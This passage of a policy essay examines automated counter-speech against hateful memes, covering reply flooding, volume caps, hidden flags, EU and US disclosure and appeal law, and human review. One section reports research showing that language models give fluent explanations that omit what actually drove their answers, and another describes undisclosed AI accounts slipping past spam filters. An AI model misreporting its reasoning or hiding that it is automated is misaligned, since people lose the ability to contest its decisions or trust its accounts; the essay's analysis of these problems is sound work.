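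Volume can change that, whatever the label says. Suppose a meme has $h$ replies from people and $m$ from machines, and a reader looks at $k$ of them, chosen at random. On average, the number of human replies they see is

$$k\cdot\frac{h}{h+m}$$

If a post has 20 human replies and one from a bot, a reader who looks at five replies at random sees an average of 4.8 from people. If bots post 180 replies instead, the average falls to 0.5. Platforms rank replies, so they could prevent this by placing automated ones last, or make it worse by placing them first. With labels, readers could tell which replies were automated, but they would still spend time scrolling past them.

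King and colleagues estimate that the Chinese government wrote only about one in 178 posts on commercial sites, but it concentrated them at chosen moments. A bot's replies could likewise fill the discussion under one critic's memes even if they made up a small share of all posts on the platform.

Labelling a government bot can even make intimidation easier. King and colleagues considered whether the Chinese posts were meant to show people that the state was watching, but thought this unlikely to work because the public couldn't tell which posts came from the government. A dissident who gets a reply from a labelled ministry bot within seconds of posting knows that the ministry is watching.

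American law offers little protection against any of this. The First Amendment barely limits the government's own propaganda and doesn't restrain private mobs, so Wu suggests holding officials responsible when they direct, fund or encourage private attacks on their critics.

A government could use the idea that speech can censor as an excuse to silence a noisy opposition. Reason's *A Law Professor's Beef With a First Amendment 'Spinning Out of Control'* accuses Wu of offering "sweeping rationales for censorship" in a later newspaper essay. A thousand citizens who each write one angry reply to a minister may drown out the minister's supporters, but they are exercising the freedom that the law protects. Rules against flooding should therefore limit automated accounts, not the number of human replies.

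### Limits on volume

A cap on automated replies would address flooding and persistence most directly, but the obvious version, a limit on each account, would not have stopped the Zurich team. The released comments came from 33 accounts over about four months, so each account posted on average once every two or three days. A limit of one reply per discussion would hardly have helped either, because the 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 discussions.

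A useful cap would therefore limit how often an operator can reply to the same person across all its accounts. Platforms would have to know who runs each automated account, which is difficult for bots other than their own. They would also need to cap the total number of automated replies a person can receive from all operators. Otherwise, 50 organisations could each send one permitted reply to the same teenager.

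A cap on automated replies would leave some hateful memes unanswered. Obermaier and colleagues note that hate speech can rise after events such as terrorist attacks, which is when a cap would stop the most replies. A person who posts 30 hateful memes a week would get perhaps one reply. The cap is still reasonable, because the 30th rebuke is unlikely to persuade someone who ignored the first, and people remain free to answer the rest.

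Existing spam filters are a poor substitute for such a cap. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes an AI account that commented on YouTube videos about diets and the "manosphere", a group of online communities concerned with masculinity. YouTube removed many of its first comments, perhaps because they contained links or a statement that a bot had written them. The account's profile also identified it as an AI agent. 404 Media reports that Reddit's filters eventually hid 21 of the Zurich team's 34 accounts but missed the other 13. Operators have a reason to hide that an account is automated if filters catch bots that disclose it and miss some that don't.

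### Limits on personal histories and access

A ban on using people's old posts to write replies would have few drawbacks. Cima and colleagues' raters found replies based on the conversation alone about as good as personalized ones, and personalization had no clear benefit in Zurich's experiment. The system would lose one strategy, pointing out that an author has contradicted an earlier post, but such replies are also the most likely to contain a false claim about a person.

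The ban would have a bigger downside if it also covered the decision to flag, because an author's earlier posts might show that a woman who uses a slur belongs to the group it insults, and so prevent a mistaken accusation. But reading those posts is a large intrusion with an uncertain benefit, so it would be better to let authors explain themselves after a private warning. The operator can enforce a cap by counting how often it has answered each account, without recording what the person said.

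Restricting access to the tools is the weakest of these limits. A company could stop some casual abuse by offering its reply system only to organisations it has checked and removing those that harass people. But Cima and colleagues' models are already public, and anyone who can run an open language model can build something similar. The restriction would mainly affect volunteers, small charities and independent researchers who want to test the system for bias. Obermaier and colleagues want individual counter-speakers to have access to reliable, transparent models. If a government decides who may use the tools, it can give them to its supporters and deny them to its critics.

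None of these limits would bind a state that runs the system itself. The most useful precaution against that danger is to keep less information, so that an official who demands a list of people who mocked a minister finds only a few weeks of flags. However, people whom the system has misjudged may need the missing records to prove the error.

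## Hidden flags, undisclosed bots and the right to appeal

People can ask for the record of a mistaken flag only if they know it exists. Often they won't, because a flag is an entry in a database, and the operator decides whether anyone else sees it.

### What the author may not know

Suppose a system flags the photograph of the crowded bus with the caption "off to my cousin's wedding". If the operator doesn't tell the meme's author about the flag, a critical reply may be the only hint that it exists. That reply may not make clear which definition the system applied, so the author can't tell whether the meme is being criticized as hateful or as bad taste.

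The flag may also have effects the author can't see. The platform might show the photograph to fewer people or count the flag towards a suspension. If the platform adds flagged memes to the examples its model uses, the mistake could also contribute to the system wrongly flagging other wedding photographs.

The person who posted the meme may not know that a machine wrote the reply, or who runs the machine. Undisclosed bots also mean that a hateful poster can more easily dismiss a real volunteer as a bot. Obermaier and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people who knew X well were more likely to think that accounts they disagreed with were bots.

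### One photograph in two systems

The same mistake can end very differently:

| Stage | Without notice | With notice, reasons and appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | The author hears nothing | The author gets a message naming the rule and the group the photograph supposedly mocks |
| Reply | An account called "Kind Neighbour" writes that mocking people's faith is hurtful | The same words appear with the label "automated reply" and the operator's name |
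| Other effects | The platform shows the photograph to fewer people and records a strike | It does the same, but the message lists both effects |
| Response | The author argues with an account that never answers | The author explains that these are relatives on their way to a wedding |
| Result | After two more mistakes, the platform suspends the account | A reviewer cancels the flag, and the platform deletes the reply and the strike and restores the photograph's reach |

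An author who isn't notified of flags first learns of them when suspended, and then has to contest three old ones at once. Notice doesn't undo all the harm, since relatives who read the accusation may never learn that the platform withdrew it. A platform could avoid this by messaging the author first and holding back the public reply for a day. The response would lose some of the speed that makes automation attractive, but that seems justified to avoid insulting a family in public.

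An appeal also depends on an accurate explanation of the flag. If the dress in the image triggered the flag but the message cites the caption, the author will defend the wrong part of the meme.

### Why a fluent explanation may be wrong about the cause

An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer. PEST's explanations can easily be plausible without being faithful. Its prompt asks for the label first and the explanation second, and a language model produces its text in order. For a meme $m$, a label $y$ and an explanation $e$, the probability of the whole answer is

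$$P(y,e\mid m)=P(y\mid m)\,P(e\mid m,y)$$

The last term means that the model generates the explanation after the label is set. If it has labelled the wedding photograph "hateful", the most likely continuation is an argument that it is hateful.

The examples in the prompt encourage this. For the misogyny memes, Rizwan and colleagues gave their explanation helper the correct label of each example and trained it to write a matching justification. This is a sensible way to get accurate examples, but the larger model's prompt then contains only explanations written to fit a known answer.

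PEST also writes an explanation and an intervention for each harmless meme that it flags by mistake. Explanations for memes labelled hateful were more negative in tone than those for memes labelled harmless, whether or not the label was right. GPT-4o tended to use words such as "mocks" and "dehumanizing" to explain why it had labelled a meme hateful. A meme's author could not tell from the tone of such an explanation whether the system had made a mistake.

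Rizwan and colleagues scored the explanations by their similarity to ones people had written, and GPT-4o reached 0.68 on Facebook's memes. This score measures how plausible an explanation is, but GPT-4o might have flagged a meme because it resembled the hateful examples in the prompt, then written a convincing sentence about the caption.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed this kind of gap in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave two older models multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. PEST's prompts also contain worked examples, but Rizwan and colleagues didn't test whether its explanations leave out the examples' influence.

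Asking for the reasons first doesn't solve the problem, because the models in that experiment already wrote their reasons before their answers. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) found the same weakness in models trained to reason at length. When a hint in the prompt changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. These rates may differ for newer models.

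Explaining first can also make a detector less accurate. *Learn Before You Judge* trained one version of a small model to give only a label and another to explain first. On Facebook's memes, the label-only version was right 72.2% of the time and the explain-first version 67.0%. On misogynist memes, the figures were 77.5% and 69.7%. The paper interprets the gap as the two tasks interfering with each other in training. If a platform has to choose, it should prefer the more accurate detector and present any generated explanation as a possible reading of the meme, not as the cause of the flag.

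A reviewer can get better evidence about the cause of a flag by changing the input. If the wedding photograph stays flagged with its caption covered, the caption alone can't explain the flag. If the flag disappears when the system retrieves different examples, the examples mattered. These tests won't always give a simple answer. When Bhaskar and colleagues hid parts of wrongly flagged memes, most of the memes they tested stayed flagged whichever part they hid.

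### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users rights to reasons and appeal only for certain decisions. It defines content moderation as activities, automated or not, that aim to detect, identify and address content that is illegal or breaks a platform's terms. Flagging a meme for breaking the terms fits this definition, but replying to a meme that the platform considers lawful and allows under its terms probably doesn't.

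Article 17 is narrower, requiring a statement of reasons when a hosting service removes a post, makes it less visible, restricts payments for it, or suspends the service or an account because of it. The statement must give the facts behind the decision and disclose any use of automation. In the adopted text published by the Council of the EU, a platform that relies on its own terms must also identify the term and explain why the post breaks it. The reasons must be specific enough for the user to appeal effectively, so a generated sentence about the wrong part of the meme could fail this requirement.

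Article 20 adds a free complaint system, in which qualified staff must supervise decisions and the platform can't rely on software alone. Users have at least six months to complain, starting when the platform informs them of its decision. The deadline therefore doesn't pass while a restriction stays hidden, but this is little help to a user who never learns of it.

Users can also take a dispute to an independent body, free or for a nominal fee. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 for a very complex case. If the platform loses, it pays the body's fees, but it doesn't have to follow the decision. Micro and small businesses are exempt from the rules on complaints and outside dispute bodies but not from Article 17, so a small forum may have to give reasons without offering a complaint system.

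Read literally, these rules cover automated counter-speech only in part:

| What the platform does | Duty to give reasons and hear complaints |
|---|---|
| Flags a meme and takes no action | No |
| Posts a reply under it | Probably not |
| Posts a reply and shows the meme to fewer people | Yes, if it considers the meme illegal or against its terms |
| Records a strike | Probably not, until the strike leads to a restriction |
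| Shows a warning that the author can dismiss | Probably not |
| Refuses to publish the meme | Probably |
| Replaces the meme with a rewritten version | Probably, because the original disappears |

A reply alone leaves the meme as visible as before, so the meme's author probably has no right to appeal, although a court could read "restriction" more broadly.

Someone who reports the wedding photograph as illegal can complain if the platform leaves it up, because Article 20 also covers decisions on users' reports. But the author, who has been falsely accused in public, has no matching right to complain about the reply. The author can report the reply to the platform as defamatory if a volunteer's bot posted it, but may have to go to court if the platform's own bot did.

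Pre-posting warnings are even harder to contest, because if the author gives up, there may be no decision to appeal against.

### When a bot must identify itself in Europe

The EU's AI Act addresses undisclosed bots through the disclosure rules in Article 50, which have applied since 2 August 2026. According to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, a late amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI to December 2027 but left Article 50 in place, with one narrow exception for older generative systems. That exception covered only the machine-readable marking of their output, and the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives its end date as 2 December 2026.

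Article 50 requires providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting directly with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) lists social media bots among the systems covered. A single exchange can count as direct interaction, even if the person didn't start it, so a bot that reads a meme and replies to its author is probably covered.

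An operator could still dispute this, because the Commission's question-and-answer page describes a "genuine two-way exchange" and excludes systems that merely provide automated responses. A bot that posts one reply and ignores every answer might seem to fit that exclusion. The guidelines more strongly support disclosure, since their example of an excluded response is an out-of-office email, which doesn't analyze anything. But they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

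Under the guidelines, an invisible watermark, a sentence in the terms of service or an ambiguous word such as "assistant" isn't enough disclosure by itself. AI agents should also disclose on whose behalf they act. For the wedding photograph, "Kind Neighbour" would have to become something like "automated reply from", followed by the name of the platform, charity or ministry responsible.

Several parts of automated counter-speech remain outside this duty:

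- Article 50's duty to disclose an interaction doesn't cover a hidden flag, because a system that works only in the background isn't interacting with anyone.
- A pre-posting warning may also fall outside it if the author can only read the warning and click past it. If the author can answer and the system responds, the duty is more likely to apply.
- A reply that AI drafts but a person properly reviews and sends is exempt too. The mere possibility that someone could step in doesn't count as review.

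Obermaier and colleagues ask how much AI involvement should require a label, and the exemption for replies that people send partly answers this. The exemption is reasonable for a volunteer who checks a draft and posts it under their own name, because readers have a person to argue with. It would be much less reasonable for an employee who approved hundreds of replies an hour without reading the memes.

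Article 50 has a separate rule for AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest. A reply with figures on fare-dodging could qualify. The organisation using the AI must label such text unless a person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility. The European Commission says this review must at least include checking the facts, so correcting the grammar isn't enough. People who use AI for purely personal purposes are exempt.

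The exception for law enforcement is more worrying. Authorities don't have to disclose an AI system that the law authorises them to use to detect or prevent crimes, and the guidelines give an undercover AI agent as an example. Since inciting hatred is a crime in much of Europe, a government could try to justify using unlabelled bots to answer hateful memes by calling it crime prevention. But the law would have to specify the purpose and protect other people's rights, and the exception wouldn't cover a bot that simply promoted tolerance.

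Breaking the rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. National authorities do most of the enforcement, but the EU's AI Office is responsible for systems built into the largest platforms.

### Narrower rules in the United States

American disclosure rules come mainly from the states and usually apply to particular uses. California's bot law, passed in 2018, prohibits using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It would not cover a bot that criticised the wedding photograph, but it might cover one that answered jokes about a minister just before an election, if its operator meant to deceive voters. More recent state laws mostly concern commercial chatbots and AI companions.

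A broader American law would have to respect the First Amendment. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court protected the right to distribute anonymous political leaflets. A label that identifies a reply as automated reveals much less than a name does, so it would be easier to defend than the European expectation that an agent disclose whom it represents. Anonymity also helps protect volunteers, whom hateful posters may harass. The platform could keep the operator's name on record and show readers only a label such as "automated reply, run by a private individual", which would give them the information they need.

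American users also have no general equivalent of Article 17. The Florida and Texas laws in *Moody v. NetChoice* required large platforms to explain individual removals, but the Supreme Court did not decide whether that requirement was constitutional. In most cases, users depend on whatever appeal the platform chooses to offer.

### What appeal figures show

Many people appeal when they can. In the "two buttons" case, the Oversight Board recommended that Facebook let users say in an appeal that their post fell under an exception, such as satire, and Meta later let them add such context. The Board reported that Meta received more than seven million appeals against hate speech removals in February 2024. Eight in ten people who appealed added context. Of those, a third chose "it was a joke" and a fifth said they had wanted to raise awareness. Some were surely making excuses, but humour and condemnation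 are also the kinds of post that detectors most often misclassify.

Many appeals succeed. The European Commission reports that users contested about 165 million moderation decisions in roughly the first two years of the Digital Services Act, and that platforms reversed about 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, the independent dispute bodies handled more than 1,800 cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

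These percentages aren't error rates, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case. Suppose a platform makes a million decisions, users contest 2% of them, and it reverses 30% of those. It has corrected 6,000 decisions, or 0.6% of the total. The 980,000 uncontested decisions could include few mistakes or many, especially if the platform told nobody about those decisions.

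The figures cover removals, suspensions and similar decisions, not automated replies. A platform that introduced such replies could report very few appeals simply because it gave authors no way to contest the replies.

### What to keep secret and what to disclose

Platforms have good reason to keep some details secret. If a notice revealed that one word had pushed a meme over the threshold, a propagandist could replace the word and post the meme again. Pre-posting warnings make this easier, because someone can upload version after version until the warning disappears. Each attempt reveals a little about the detector at no risk to the author. A platform can limit such tests, but it can't prevent them without also withholding warnings from people who would benefit.

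Identifying the people who report memes could expose them to retaliation. A group could also file thousands of baseless appeals to delay everyone else's. The Digital Services Act already requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who often submit manifestly unfounded ones.

None of this justifies hiding a flag once it has consequences. A person whose wedding photograph was wrongly flagged has no violation to hide, and a propagandist who sees a public reply already knows that the meme was flagged. The platform can disclose the rule it applied and the group it thinks the meme attacks while keeping its thresholds, example memes and methods for finding coordinated accounts secret.

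At a minimum, a public reply should carry a visible label, and the meme's author should receive a private notice. The notice should give the rule, the supposed target and every effect on the meme or the account, and include a simple way to object. The platform should hide the reply while an objection is pending. If the objection succeeds, the platform should reverse every effect of the flag, including any use of the meme as an example of hate.

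A pre-posting warning needs to tell the author only that software produced it, whether they can still post, and whether the platform will record their choice. Ideally, the platform would keep no record when someone dismisses a warning or decides not to post the meme. Users don't need a notice for each flag that leads to no action, since that would alarm them needlessly, but they should be able to look these flags up. Obermaier and colleagues similarly propose telling people how a platform's AI evaluates their content.

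Notices also make appeals possible with less risk to privacy, because the author can keep a copy as proof of what happened and the platform doesn't need a permanent list of suspected hateful posters. The platform would keep the details of a contested decision until the appeal ends, and delete the rest when the appeal deadline passes. In the EU, people have at least six months to appeal decisions under Article 20, so the platform would have to keep records for longer than the few weeks that would best protect people from a government demanding the list.

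## Human review as a safeguard

An appeal brings a person into the process only after a system has acted. People can also step in earlier, and "human review" may mean any of four arrangements, which catch different mistakes:

| What the person does | Mistakes they can catch | Mistakes they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the meme and writes the reply with AI help | A wrong target, reading or tone, before anyone sees it | Hateful memes nobody finds, and the writer's own prejudices |
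| Approves each reply before it appears | Mistaken flags and bad replies | Hateful memes the system didn't flag, and errors that seem right to the reviewer too |
| Checks a sample afterwards | Patterns, such as too many flags on one group's jokes | Nearly every individual mistake |
| Hears appeals | Mistakes that only the author can explain | Mistakes the author never hears of or doesn't contest |

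*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual terms for human oversight. A person who approves each decision is "in the loop", one who steps in for exceptions is "on the loop", and one who sets goals and reviews overall performance is "over the loop". An operator could truthfully advertise human oversight under any of these arrangements.

A volunteer looking for hateful memes would scroll past the photograph of the crowded bus captioned "off to my cousin's wedding". Someone who approves replies would see it in a queue, next to a machine's explanation of how it mocks a religion. A sample check would probably miss it. In an appeal, the author can explain that the passengers are relatives, and no other arrangement reliably brings in that kind of information.

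### The hours it takes

At PEST's error rates, 100,000 memes of which 1% are hateful produce about 24,300 flags, and only 843 of those are right. If a person spends one minute on each flag, checking them all takes about 405 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work. In general, the number of hours is

$$H=\frac{t\,N\,\bigl(b\,r+(1-b)\,f\bigr)}{60}$$

where $t$ is the number of minutes per flag, $N$ is the number of memes, and $b$, $r$ and $f$ are, as before, the base rate, the recall and the share of harmless memes flagged. Lowering $f$ makes a large difference, even if the system finds no more hate than before:

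| Harmless memes flagged | Flags | Hours to check them, at 1 minute each | Hours to write a reply to each, at 6 to 8 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.7% (PEST) | 24,300 | 405 | 2,430 to 3,240 |
| 1% | 1,833 | 31 | 183 to 244 |
| 0.1% | 942 | 16 | 94 to 126 |

The last column uses the time MemeGuard's annotators needed to write a reply. Jha and colleagues report that assessing a finished reply took another two to three minutes, so one minute per flag may be optimistic. Their assessors scored four qualities of each reply but didn't have to decide whether the meme deserved a reply.

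Improving the detector saves more labour than speeding up the writing of replies. With the best detector in the table, people could check every flag and write all 843 warranted replies by hand in 100 to 128 hours. Checking PEST's flags alone takes more than three times as long.

A large platform would still need many reviewers. If it received 10 million memes a day and each check took one minute, it would need about 5,000 people on eight-hour shifts at PEST's rates, or about 200 if the system flagged only 0.1% of harmless memes.

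Checking a sample of flags takes much less time than checking them all. A reviewer could check 400 randomly chosen flags in under seven hours and estimate the share of mistakes to within about five percentage points. But this would correct fewer than 2% of the replies. Finding missed hate would require a second sample, drawn from memes the system didn't flag. At PEST's rates, 1,000 such memes would include only about two hateful ones.

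### Whether reviewers catch the mistakes

The hours spent on review help only if reviewers can spot mistaken flags. Suppose a reviewer approves every correct flag and rejects 80% of the mistaken ones. At PEST's rates, the platform would still publish about 4,700 mistaken replies alongside 843 deserved ones. A second, equally good reviewer who checked everything the first had approved would add 92 hours of work, and mistaken replies would still outnumber deserved ones. If the system flagged only 1% of harmless memes, a single reviewer would leave about 198 mistaken replies, or 19% of the total. Human review therefore can't make up for a detector that flags too many harmless memes.

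The 80% figure is only an illustration, though trained people correctly judged just 85% of Facebook's test memes in 2020. Reviewers may also do worse when they see a machine's answer first. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount evidence against them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. A review screen where people can approve a reply with one click but must give written reasons to reject it would therefore encourage mistakes.

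Other evidence is mixed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer, and another in which Kentucky judges adjusted to a risk-scoring tool's recommendations but then returned to their old habits. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine of the collected studies found automation bias and four did not. The bias was weak or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Five of the nine studies that found bias used online workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to hurry.

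Paid moderators fall somewhere between these groups. They do real moderation work, but an employer may reward them for speed, and they may know little about the community a meme mentions. An operator could reduce reviewers' deference by asking them to judge the meme before they see the flag's explanation, since PEST generates explanations to support whichever label it has assigned. That would take longer, which is another reason to begin with fewer flags.

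In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green objects to relying on reviewers at all. Green argues that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect of them, so the policies make faulty systems look acceptable without fixing them. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm in the first place and to show evidence that its form of oversight works.

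Green was writing about governments, but the same demand makes sense for a platform's bot. Before launch, the operator could add memes with known correct labels to the review queue and count how many mistaken flags the reviewers reject. None of the four meme systems' developers measured this.

### Reviewers' judgement and welfare

Obermaier and colleagues cite research in which women and men sometimes disagreed about whether implicitly sexist posts were hateful, but not about explicit ones. A review team drawn from one group may therefore misjudge subtle cases, which include many memes.

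This problem is worse when reviewers don't know the language or culture behind a meme. A reviewer who knows no Hindi would miss the pun in the joke about girls named Naina. In a 2023 interview for *Counterspeakers' Perspectives* (Mun, Buerger and colleagues, 2024), an experienced counter-speaker objected that AI models learn from Western data, even though hate speech differs between Cameroon and the United States. A reviewer in the United States would have the same gap in knowledge as the model and would struggle to correct it.

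Developers don't always consult the people who know most about countering hate. *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 74 computer science studies of counter-speech. In 26 of the resources examined, the studies' own researchers or other academics labelled or evaluated the replies. Some papers called these people "experts", a term that other papers reserve for staff of anti-hate organisations.

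Recruiting reviewers from the communities that hateful memes attack is the obvious remedy, but the memes are likely to hurt those reviewers most. Obermaier and colleagues warn that reading large amounts of offensive material can have severe psychological effects on the people who label it.

Careful planning can reduce the harm. For *CATCH-ME if you RAG* (2026), Bonaldi, Martone and Guerini worked with 23 fact-checkers and NGO staff, who wrote and edited invented exchanges with hateful posters. The team spread the work over about 18 months and held meetings every two weeks to discuss difficulties. No major problems emerged, probably because the participants had long experience with such material. A moderator who checks 480 memes in a shift works much faster and often lacks that experience.

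Better detectors also make each hour of review more unpleasant. At one minute per flag, a person who checks PEST's flags sees about two hateful memes an hour. If the system flagged only 0.1% of harmless memes, the reviewer would see about 54 an hour. The total number of hateful memes stays the same, but most of the harmless memes between them are gone. The operator should use some of the time saved to shorten reviewers' shifts.

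### The Colombian police cartoon

A person's mistake can also spread through automation. In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the crest of the country's National Police. The Oversight Board describes three uniformed figures with raised batons who appear to be kicking and beating someone. The cartoon criticised police violence, but a human reviewer at Meta, Facebook's parent company, had wrongly added it to a bank of forbidden images. Software removed posts that matched the bank, and it took down this user's post after 16 months.

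The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) overturned Meta's removal of the cartoon. Of the 215 users who had appealed against removals of the cartoon, 98% had won. Meta still left the image in its bank of content for automatic removal until the case reached the Board. Reviewers usually made the right decision on appeal, but each decision restored only one post, and the software kept removing others.

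The Oversight Board told Meta to quickly take out images that had been wrongly added to its bank. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, Meta responded that it had begun testing a "hygiene sweep", which uses appeals to look for the causes of mistaken removals.

Matching is useful because a correct decision also covers every copy of an image, and people copy memes constantly. But a system that writes replies could repeat a mistake even more widely than the bank that stored the cartoon did. In PEST, one lawful meme with the wrong label could serve as an example for many others that are merely similar. After a few successful appeals about the same image, the operator should pause all automatic action against it, correct the stored label and review earlier decisions.

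### What counter-speakers want from AI

The software makes the fewest decisions when a person chooses the meme and writes the reply with its help. In 2023, Mun and colleagues interviewed ten experienced counter-speakers and surveyed 342 social media users, nearly all American, about what help they would want. Some of the counter-speakers wanted software to find hateful posts, which took one of them up to two hours, but they wanted full control over everything after that. The survey participants were more open to automation, and some wanted a system to handle the whole process.

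People in both groups worried about authenticity. One interviewee thought a reply would lose all credibility if readers discovered that a bot had written it. A survey participant liked that they could blame the AI if something went wrong. That attitude could weaken human review, because someone who can blame the AI has less reason to check its work.

The survey also suggests that writing responses faster would remove only a minor obstacle. Of the participants who had seen hate speech, 21% said they had stayed silent for lack of time, while 73% thought a response would have no impact.

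*Behind the Counter* (Kumar, 2024) surveyed 458 people in the United States and found more reluctance. Of the written answers, 71.7% expressed reservations about using AI to write counter-speech and 38.5% gave reasons in favour. People who had been targets of online hate were less willing to use AI this way, but that link is weak evidence about any individual, since all the factors in the analysis together explained only about 6% of the differences in willingness.

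These surveys date from the early days of ChatGPT. In a more recent study, *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech*, Schmidt and Koch (2026) built a browser tool that requires users to enter their own ideas and then offers three replies to edit. Ten people answered three hateful posts without help, then the same posts with the tool. The average time per reply rose from 2.52 to 3.88 minutes, although practice should have made the second round quicker.

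Schmidt and Koch interviewed five of the ten participants. Contributing ideas, choosing a reply and editing it helped them feel responsible for the result. But all five wanted a wider range of styles, and one disliked the "textbook phrases" of sympathy for the hateful poster. The tool's instructions ranked its guidelines, including one on empathy, above the user's requests, so a person under attack who wanted to express anger had to work against the software. Even an optional assistant can therefore narrow what people say, and its users should be able to turn such defaults off.

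Other participants rated the assisted replies higher on all five qualities measured, especially empathy, where the average rose from 3.11 to 3.98 out of 5. However, the raters agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance, and sometimes less.

In Bonaldi and colleagues' study, experts took 235.5 seconds per message to write a dialogue from scratch, including the hateful messages they invented, and 96.5 seconds to correct a complete machine-written one. The corrected dialogues were more repetitive, and the researchers conclude that the drafts partly biased the experts' choice of words.

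The two results are compatible because the experts started from a finished text, while Schmidt and Koch's participants had to supply ideas and compare alternatives. The experts' method was quicker, but it is closer to approving a reply than to writing one, so volunteers who want to save time may have to give up some authorship of their replies.

### Audits and responsibility

Obermaier and colleagues want AI to support counter-speakers, not replace them. They recommend that developers involve community managers, regular counter-speakers and ordinary users in evaluating the tools. They also suggest that people read a draft aloud, or imagine sending it to a relative, before posting it. A moderator with 480 flags to check in a shift doesn't have time for this, though a volunteer can easily do it.

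Their more important recommendation is regular independent audits that take several groups' perspectives into account. Auditors can find unequal treatment that a reviewer who sees one meme at a time may miss. Obermaier and colleagues also call for strict enforcement of the Digital Services Act's rules on audits and data access. The Act's audits cover only the largest platforms and search engines, so a small forum or a charity's bot would need a cheaper outside check.

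They propose a model of shared responsibility, in which governments, platforms and users each have a defined role. This is sensible for reducing hate in general, but when a family is falsely accused in public, one party has to answer for it. That should be the operator, who chose the detector and decided how much time reviewers would have. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the alternative a "moral crumple zone", where a person takes the blame for a system they barely control.

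### The case for full automation

Many developers would rather not involve human reviewers. *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026) notes that much of the field has favoured bots that confront posts directly. The arguments for this are speed, scale and sparing people from reading hate all day. If reviewers also defer to the machine, human review delays replies and distresses reviewers while adding little protection.

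How far these reasons justify automation depends on what the system does:

| Intervention | Who can stop a mistake without a reviewer | Review it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Draft for a volunteer | The volunteer | Occasional audits |
| Private warning that the author can dismiss | The author | Regular sample checks |
| Public reply | Nobody | Approval of each reply |
| Rewritten meme | The author, if the platform asks first | The author's consent each time |
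| Blocked meme | Nobody | A person's decision and an appeal |

Automation is easiest to defend for private warnings that people see before they post a meme. Approving each warning by hand would make everyone wait, and reviewers would have to read memes that might never be published. Reviewers still need to check a sample of the warnings, because people who give up on a harmless joke after a mistaken warning rarely complain.

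Speed matters most for blocking, since removing a call for immediate violence a day late may achieve nothing. A platform could let software hold such a meme for an hour or two while a person decides whether to block it, and release it automatically if nobody does. Few memes would qualify, so reviewing them would be affordable. Most hateful memes aren't emergencies, so a person should decide before the platform blocks them.

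A company's reviewer cannot replace the author's consent to a rewrite, because only the author knows whether the new version still expresses what they meant.

Public replies are the hardest case because requiring a person to approve each one limits how many a system can send. A platform could relax that requirement for a narrow class of memes, such as exact copies of an image that several reviewers have already judged, if the reply corrects a factual claim in the image and doesn't accuse the poster. It should do so only after an independent audit finds very few mistakes among ordinary memes, and it should restore full review if successful appeals increase.
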